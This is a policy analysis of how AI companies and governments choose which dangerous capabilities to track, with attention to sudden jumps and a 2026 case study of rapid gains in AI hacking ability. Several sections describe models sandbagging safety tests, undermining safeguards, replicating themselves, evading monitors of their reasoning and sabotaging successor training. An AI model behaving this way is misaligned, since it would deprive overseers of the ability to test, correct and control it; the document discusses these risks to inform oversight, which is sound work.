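Some of the worst harms would build up slowly. For example, a government could use AI to read every citizen's messages and tighten its control over many years. Because this harm would not be sudden, it would have to qualify as irremediable, but nobody could know beforehand whether citizens would still be able to remove such a government. Meta acknowledges that serious harms may fail its criteria because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them, and it handles those through other safety processes.

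This last criterion covers how quickly a harm would be felt, not how quickly the capability might arrive. None of the five covers whether a capability is likely to jump, or whether defenders could prepare in time if it did. They would therefore include a capability that improves predictably for ten years and then enables a devastating attack, but might exclude one that appears overnight and does its damage over five years. The criteria are reasonable for choosing which dangers to guard against, but they do not identify which dangers would be worse if the capability arrived suddenly.

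### OpenAI's second tier

OpenAI places five other capabilities in what it calls Research Categories. It promises to study how they might cause harm, develop ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible. It does not promise to test for them with every release, and it sets no thresholds for them. The five are:

- working towards a harmful goal over a long series of steps without human direction
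- sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- surviving, copying itself and gaining resources without human help
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

Some of these are in the second tier because nobody understands the danger well enough to set a threshold. Others may do no harm themselves but could disable the protections against other harms. Sandbagging is the clearest example, since it undermines every other test. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, the framework sensibly suggests finding a way to overcome it or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability, but OpenAI has not promised to look for it each time.

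OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the second tier partly because building them requires fissile material and specialised equipment. This is a stronger argument than the difficulty of testing, because a sudden improvement in a model's advice would not give anyone enriched uranium. Google still covers nuclear weapons, but through a combined level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

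Anthropic and OpenAI have both given autonomous replication a lower priority. Anthropic once treated it as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but in October 2024 made it a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it had decided that the levels it first considered did not need those safeguards. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that its account of the danger was not mature enough for tracking. Its definition also excludes replication that relies on a tracked capability, so a model that spread by hacking into other computers would count as a cyber threat. It seems reasonable to leave the narrower danger that remains in the second tier while the hacking tests cover the most worrying route.

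*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, says that even the first tier does not commit OpenAI to much. It also points out that only the cyber thresholds trigger safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement requires only stronger security, which mainly protects against theft.

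### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. Anthropic assumes the team has millions of dollars and includes recent PhD graduates from top universities, because it considers such a team a realistic attacker.

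A separate threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It depends on how much an organisation relies on a model and what it lets the model access, as well as on the model's ability to act alone and deceive people. Anthropic asks whether a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. At present it thinks this applies mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. An organisation could cross this threshold overnight by giving an existing model access to more of its systems, and no capability test would detect the change.

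The remaining threshold is for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It expects AI systems to be strong in this field, and progress there could speed up every other danger. It also finds AI research easier to assess than the other fields, a reason similar to OpenAI's "measurable" criterion.

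None of the four thresholds covers cyber attacks, and Anthropic gives no specific reason in the policy for leaving them out. It describes the policy as deliberately limited to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The company can still test hacking skills and restrict a model because of them, but the policy sets no level of hacking skill at which safeguards must change. Even a rise like the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the simulated network attack would not in itself cross a threshold.

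Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that its most capable models are safe. Otherwise, it relies mainly on published plans and on risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

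### Google's critical levels and alerts

Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. That set defines a critical capability level. This method should keep irrelevant skills off the list, but its results are hard to see in the published levels. For cyber attacks, a model reaches the critical level when it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This definition restates the harm without naming the skills that would cause it, so an outsider can't tell which test result would show that a model had reached the level.

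In April 2026, Google added two "tracked capability levels", which are set lower than its critical ones. A model reaches the first when its help with weapons creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm. It reaches the second, which covers stealth and situational awareness, when it can discover enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the danger periodically, including for high-risk uses within the company. These intermediate levels are useful because a company whose model reaches one knows it should prepare for worse. Google has not set them for cyber attacks or manipulation.

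Google also sets alert thresholds. Reaching one means that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small, Google may test more often or move the alert. None of the other three frameworks links the size of the margin to the pace of progress as clearly. In the earlier worked example, an alert three doublings below the threshold gave 10.8 months of warning at 3.6 months per doubling. If progress became twice as fast, Google would need to set the alert six doublings below the threshold to get the same warning.

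However, Google says only that it "may" make these adjustments, and it publishes neither the alerts nor the size of the buffer. It can also adjust an alert after a model has triggered it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That may be reasonable when the test has become too easy for the model. But without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether an adjustment was justified or just convenient.

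Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months that could show a safety margin of six times the current scale of training. In October 2024, it dropped the fixed margin and allowed up to six months between tests. Anthropic (2026) explains that it could not predict the margin with confidence and that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It thought the change was safe because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, reasoning that would fail if a capability jumped suddenly. It acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

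### When does AI research count as accelerating?

Most thresholds describe a level of ability, regardless of how quickly a model reaches it. The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to defining a jump, because each includes a change in the pace of progress.

| | Change in pace | Amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of AI | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five |
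| OpenAI (Critical) | A generation's gain in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A research agent better than any human scientist |
| Google | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

Anthropic and OpenAI consider the threshold crossed if a model meets either column. Google treats each column as a separate critical level and recommends stronger security for full automation.

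Anthropic explains its doubled rate with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much from each unit of it. Together these make a ninefold effective scale-up. Progress at double the rate fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. More generally:

effective scale-up = g^(k × t)

Here g is the normal yearly scale-up, k is the pace relative to normal and t is the time in years. A company that mistook an 18-fold scale-up for a doubled pace would raise an alert when the pace was only about 1.3 times normal.

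| Pace | Scale-up after three months | Scale-up after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Twice normal (Anthropic) | 3 times | 81 times |
| Five times normal (OpenAI) | 15.6 times | 59,049 times |

The last row only illustrates how demanding OpenAI's indicator is, because OpenAI counts model generations instead of effective scale-up. Its example is the step from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks for the same step at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time OpenAI had observed several months at the faster pace, it would already have the models that the threshold was meant to warn about. The research agent is its leading indicator, but OpenAI does not specify how to tell when an agent is superhuman.

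Anthropic's rule can give an earlier warning because it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. The company compares the new pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Using a period before AI contributed much keeps the baseline from rising as AI speeds up the work. OpenAI prevents the same rise by fixing its baseline at 2024. Google's baseline, "historical rates," could mean last year's or the last decade's.

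Anthropic has revised its rule twice. In April 2026, it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In July, it decided that constant or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argues that if other causes of slowdown keep offsetting AI's help, the pace might well continue as before instead of accelerating. This is the right choice for warning time, because plans based on the old pace would still hold, but it means that AI could do a large share of the research without triggering the rule.

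These conditions also exclude a single jump. If a company released one model a year ahead of trend and then returned to the normal pace, the jump would not trigger OpenAI's indicator, because the faster pace has to last for several months. It probably wouldn't trigger Anthropic's rule either, because the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The thresholds are meant to detect AI improving itself, and a one-off advance may not be a sign of that, but the company would still have a year less to prepare.

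All three companies also require that AI caused the acceleration, though Anthropic needs only a plausible case that it did. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, just short of a doubling, but had no decisive evidence of the cause. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic was near its threshold. Anthropic had similar trouble with an earlier version of its research threshold in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

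Measuring a model's ability to automate AI research is easier in one respect than measuring its abilities in biology. A company usually has to worry that an attacker will get more out of a model than its own testers did. But Google doesn't expect other groups to work much harder at automating AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. However, most of this evidence is private.

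Meta has no numerical threshold, but it describes the problem well in a scenario where AI development accelerates until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. The scenario compares progress with the time needed to respond, and that comparison matters more than any fixed multiple. Meta also promises "expedited updates" on the risks of its internal models if it finds an unprecedentedly rapid increase in any capability its framework covers. It does not define "unprecedentedly rapid", but no other framework of the four makes this kind of commitment. The promise would apply to a jump in biology or hacking as well as in AI research.

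### Should persuasion be on the list?

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which had been on its list since the first version of its framework. Later that year, Google added harmful manipulation to its own list.

OpenAI gave several reasons for not tracking persuasion. It already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated attempts to do so. It thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as labels that show where a picture or video came from. It also concluded that the risks did not meet its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm. It did not say which of the other criteria persuasion failed.

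Google's critical level describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google labels this level exploratory and expects to revise it. It recommends only fairly modest protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

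Google and OpenAI both see manipulation as a problem that society can partly resist. Google treats this as a reason for lighter protection, whereas OpenAI treated it as a reason to leave persuasion out of its framework. They disagree mostly about what a list of tracked capabilities is for. OpenAI's choice is easy to defend if every entry brings burdensome safeguards, but much harder to justify if an entry can simply mean regular testing.

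Critics objected to the change at once. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, told Fortune that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The best evidence since then supports his point about persuasiveness, but doesn't necessarily show that the change was a mistake. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to individuals, but they also tended to make the models less accurate.

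The study shows that researchers can measure persuasion, so a lack of tests is not a good reason to leave it off a list. It also suggests that persuasion could jump if a developer or political group trained an existing model to persuade without making it better at anything else. A general measure of ability would give no warning of such a jump. But the study doesn't establish that the harm would be severe. Its participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a propagandist would first have to reach people. A shift in opinion after one conversation is also much less serious than a war or a stolen election.

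OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into its documents in response to new legal requirements. In May, it published a governance framework to show how its practices fit those requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion, but doesn't divide it into capability tiers as it does the other dangers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

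Monitoring after release can show whether real campaigns reach anyone, which a laboratory study can't. But it covers only what people do with OpenAI's own services, and it detects a campaign only after it has begun. Meta has no category for political manipulation, but its cyber list includes large-scale scams in which an AI system chooses victims, gains their trust and moves the money. Fraud is easier to define than undue political influence, and its victims can count their losses. Fraud and political persuasion also rely on many of the same skills, so a sudden improvement in running scams would be a reason to check for one in political persuasion.

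## How do governments choose which capabilities to track?

Governments track many of the same dangers as AI companies, and most of their lists include help with weapons and hacking. The lists differ much more in who can change them and how easily. In the United States, a 2023 executive order named three dangers, the next president revoked it, and a new order in June 2026 set up a threshold for hacking alone.

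| | What it lists | Who chose it | Test for inclusion | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Weapons help, hacking, evading human control | The president | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | The three were examples, so others could count |
| US order, 2026 | Hacking | The president | None stated | A new order; the NSA's director sets the threshold |
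| EU code of practice | Weapons help, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Independent experts, with official approval | The AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Companies add risks for their own models; a revised code changes the four |
| California and New York | Weapons help, unsupervised cyber attacks and crimes, evading control | State legislatures | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | New legislation |
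| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological misuse, hacking, crime, autonomous AI and others | The institute and ministers | Potential for serious harm, especially to security | A decision by the government |

### The 2023 order and its computing limits

President Biden signed the first American list into force on 30 October 2023. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be. It gave three examples of such tasks:

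- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

Because the three dangers listed were only examples, a model that posed a different danger could have met the definition without any amendment. The definition also applied regardless of a model's safeguards, so it depended on what the model could do rather than how much harm it was likely to cause.

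Companies can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but a specialised model can become good at biological design with far less computing power than a general one needs.

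The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, which it defined as those with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 calculations a second. That figure makes the two limits easier to picture:

training time = calculations needed ÷ calculations per second

At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general limit and 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to reach the biological limit. Real training runs are slower because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum, but the biological limit could still apply to laboratories with far fewer resources than a leading company.

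Companies can estimate how much computing power a model will use before they train it, so the order could require them to report planned training as well as finished models. Officials could therefore have heard about a model months before anyone could test it. But a better training method can produce a jump in capability without extra computing power, and a limit based on computing power would miss it. The biological limit also became less selective as models grew. Pannu and colleagues note that developers have since built genomic models that exceed it.

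Companies also had to share their red-teaming results. Until the government issued guidance on how to test, that meant any results on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Unlike the first list, this one included self-replication but left out chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and deception. It covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it.

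An instruction to the Energy Department came close to requiring monitoring for sudden jumps. The department had to develop tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and these tests had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, meaning what models might soon be able to do. Most company thresholds cover only what a model can do now.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duties after less than fifteen months.

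### A federal threshold for hacking alone

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, now guides federal testing. It told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are over the threshold.

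The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a Lawfare article. The final text rules out reading the order as a licensing requirement.

Measuring hacking ability directly is better than counting calculations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls a government benchmark of this kind a stronger basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order provided. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train towards them. But outsiders can't see whether scores are rising faster than before, or whether the NSA has moved the threshold.

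The larger problem is that the threshold covers only hacking. A model that became much better at biology but no better at hacking would not become a covered model. The order doesn't explain this choice, but its other provisions are almost entirely about cyber security. It came two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that announcement as the trigger, and an order written in response to one jump is a poor guide to which capability will jump next.

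The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps even for hacking: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not itself define a covered frontier model.

The government has other powers it can use when it objects to a model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps are effectively licensing. If so, officials can act on whatever worries them about a model, and the published order is only a partial guide to which capabilities matter to them.

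### What the government won't disclose

The administration finished the framework around the start of August 2026 but has not published it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests were ready, but the official had not explained which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding everything it had found (30 records and 60 pages).

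Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the 30 withheld records. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and another is a draft of the June order. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners may receive a model early. The government argues that disclosing the records could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

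The government can easily justify keeping its test questions and customers secret, but it has less reason to hide the whole framework. It could publish which capabilities it tests and what happens when a model crosses a threshold without revealing any questions. Until it does, a biologist or rival developer who thinks a capability is missing can't check.

The Commerce Department also has its own centre for testing AI models, which its standards agency, NIST, launched as an institute under the 2023 order. The institute's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for making results public or include every leading developer.

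The centre has since become less visible. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

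The centre is also interested in capabilities other than hacking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the centre. The centre may therefore notice a jump in chemistry, but such a jump would have no consequences under the June order.

### Europe's four risks and its open question

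The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these as risks that are specific to such models' most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts turned this definition into a code of practice, published in July 2025, after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

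Signatories must assess four specified risks for every model the safety chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company can't drop any of the four on the grounds that the danger is implausible or hard to measure. OpenAI's own criteria allow it to leave a capability off its list for either reason.

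Companies also follow a separate procedure in the code to look for risks beyond these four. A company first lists what its model might do in each area of harm in the Act, then considers the features that make a risk systemic. Some of these features closely match the tests for whether a sudden jump matters, including whether harm could arrive faster than anyone can reduce it, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. If a risk qualifies, the company must assess it in the same way as the four.

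This is the only procedure among the government lists that requires someone to look for unlisted dangers in each new model. Its weakness is that the company itself does the search, and finding a fifth risk would give it more work and perhaps a reason to delay a release.

The code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Monitoring for sudden jumps requires a stated expectation to compare against, and these estimates come close to providing one. If a company forecasts that a model will reach the next tier in eighteen months and one does so in six, the regulator has evidence of a jump without devising its own measure of progress. The forecasts would be more useful if outsiders could compare them with what happened, but the code does not require companies to publish them in full.

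Pannu and colleagues note that the Act excludes models used only for scientific research. It may therefore not cover a specialised model for designing viruses, even though it covers a chatbot that only discusses them.

### How the laws changed OpenAI's list

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows what these rules have changed so far. It covers weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI does not track the last two as categories on its own list. The framework's definition of loss of control includes the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which follows the European code, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which follows Californian law.

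OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. In the first, a model can complete complicated tasks, but less well than human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations when prompted. In the second, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. In the third, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

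These tiers give OpenAI something to measure for sandbagging and evasion, which its own policy places in a secondary category without thresholds. But each tier combines skill and stealth. A model that suddenly became very good at hiding its behaviour but remained mediocre at research would not fit any tier well, and OpenAI would have to decide whether skill or stealth mattered more. It calls all the loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself.

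The effect on manipulation is even smaller, because OpenAI's framework names it as a risk but sets no tiers for it. The code also requires companies to search for other risks, but OpenAI's public framework covers only the four that Europe specified. OpenAI may have looked carefully and found no others, or it may have treated the specified list as the whole task.

The framework is easier to change than a law. OpenAI's safety advisers, executives and legal staff can propose updates, and the legal staff help decide which are necessary. Board committees oversee major changes, and the company promises to publish them with reasons within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year, considering changes in what models can do. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether to update the risk report. A jump could happen well within that interval, although OpenAI says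 it may run lighter tests when it believes a model's risks have changed.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Besides exceeding the minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, a single incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

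- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses essentially the same definition. The bill legislators passed in 2025 instead covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, and did not list evading control separately. The governor signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

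Both state laws count a cyber attack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That clause does not clearly apply if a criminal directs the attack and uses the model as an assistant, however much damage results. The European code covers both cases, because it includes attacks that a model makes easier for people as well as those it can carry out alone. Neither state's definition includes political manipulation.

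Only legislators can add a danger to either definition. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the state's law covers. A frontier model currently means one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same figure as in the 2023 federal order, and that threshold will need review as training methods improve. The department's annual review does not have to consider whether the three kinds of danger are still the right ones.

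### Britain's changing priorities

Britain's AI institute can change its priorities without new legislation. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Pannu and colleagues quote its early aim of containing risks that could cause large-scale harm if left unchecked, especially those from chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. Its first plans also covered loss of control and AI's wider effects on society.

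In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. They also added a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, jointly with the interior ministry. Ministers based these changes on their view of the institute's purpose, and no published test showed that any of these dangers had grown or shrunk.

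Even so, the institute's work is still broader than its new name suggests. It studies autonomous AI systems and how AI influences people, and its researchers helped run the large persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The institute can study a capability without imposing any duty on a company, so it is well suited to monitoring doubtful cases. But nobody has to act on a worrying result, and the institute depends largely on companies to give it access voluntarily.

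### The nearest thing to a Chinese list

China has no official public list that ties dangerous capabilities to thresholds the way Western companies' lists do. A national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers several familiar dangers, including cyber attacks, access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI escaping human control. But it is guidance and does not set a test result at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards.

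China's more detailed official list concerns what chatbots say. A national standard for generative AI services sets out 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy violations and content that threatens state power. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it regularly. The tests are demanding by international standards, but they check for forbidden or harmful content, so a model could pass every question and still be much better than its predecessor at attacking a power grid.

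### Reporting a danger nobody listed

In June 2024, a group of researchers proposed a way to report unexpected capabilities to officials. They called it coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities and based it on a computer security practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

An AI company, government tester or independent researcher who found a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the important reports to groups of agencies responsible for particular dangers, giving them as much time as possible to respond before the findings became public.

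The proposal included two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer discovers before release that its model can attack computer systems in a new way, and the government and AI companies use the same ability to protect vital infrastructure. In the other, someone improves a free biological design tool, and it becomes noticeably better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool because it is already public, but officials can follow its progress and start work on countermeasures.

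This would help most with dangers that fit no existing category. None of the government lists includes the ability to find hidden submarines, for example. If a company discovered that its model was unexpectedly good at interpreting ocean sensor data, its staff would at least know whom to call.

Deciding what to report is difficult. Many experts whom the researchers interviewed thought existing definitions of dual-use capabilities were too vague. If the duty to report were vague, cautious companies might send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might report nothing because they weren't sure the law would protect them. The researchers wanted a shared vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency, but they assumed that good tests would exist and did not try to provide them. A collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would also be an attractive target for theft. The Congressional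 Research Service raises the same concern about the sensitive information that the June 2026 order would gather in federal systems.

No government has built the full system, and US reporting requirements weakened when the 2023 order ended. The June 2026 order created a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It would handle a flaw that an AI model had found, but it has no stated role in receiving reports that a model had become far better at finding flaws, let alone at biology.

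State laws mostly require reports after something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. In California, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count, though a careful company would hope to find it there first. California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a jump before release, but only if it falls within one of the three kinds of danger the law names.

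Europe's rules go furthest. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks when they put it on the market, including any risks they identified beyond the specified four. A regulator could therefore learn of an unexpected danger, but only if the company looked for it, recognised it and judged it systemic. An independent researcher who discovered the same danger in a published model would have no equivalent duty to report it.

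## What happened when capabilities jumped in 2026?

AI systems became much better at both hacking and mathematics in 2026. Most company and government lists of capabilities to monitor already included hacking, but none included mathematics. Comparing the two therefore shows how much listing a capability helps when it improves quickly, and what happens when nobody has agreed to monitor it.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

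OpenAI knew by late 2025 that its models were getting better at hacking. Their success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains that the company therefore began planning as though each new model could reach the High level in its framework. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

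On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

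Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

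OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra two widely used, well-protected targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on each. The browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version.

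The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a separate set of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real software and hardware, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long operations with many stages | 27% | 59% |
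| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular had sorted the challenges into easy, medium and hard by how difficult it expected them to be, but Sol did about equally well on all three groups. Human expectations of difficulty were evidently a poor guide to which challenges Sol would fail.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The published case for the Critical rating therefore depends mainly on the work of OpenAI's own experts on two targets, although the definition refers to "many" systems. Choosing the stricter label was still sensible, because a false alarm would have delayed OpenAI, while missing a real danger could have done much more harm to other people.

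### Was it a jump?

The best independent evidence comes from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. It measures time horizons as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the doubling time was eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

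AISI could not tell how much better the two models were, because the longest task in its tests takes an expert 12 hours and both models solved almost all tasks of that length. It also could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task to keep scores comparable, whereas it allowed up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. Newer models benefit most from a larger allowance, so the scores probably understate recent progress. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

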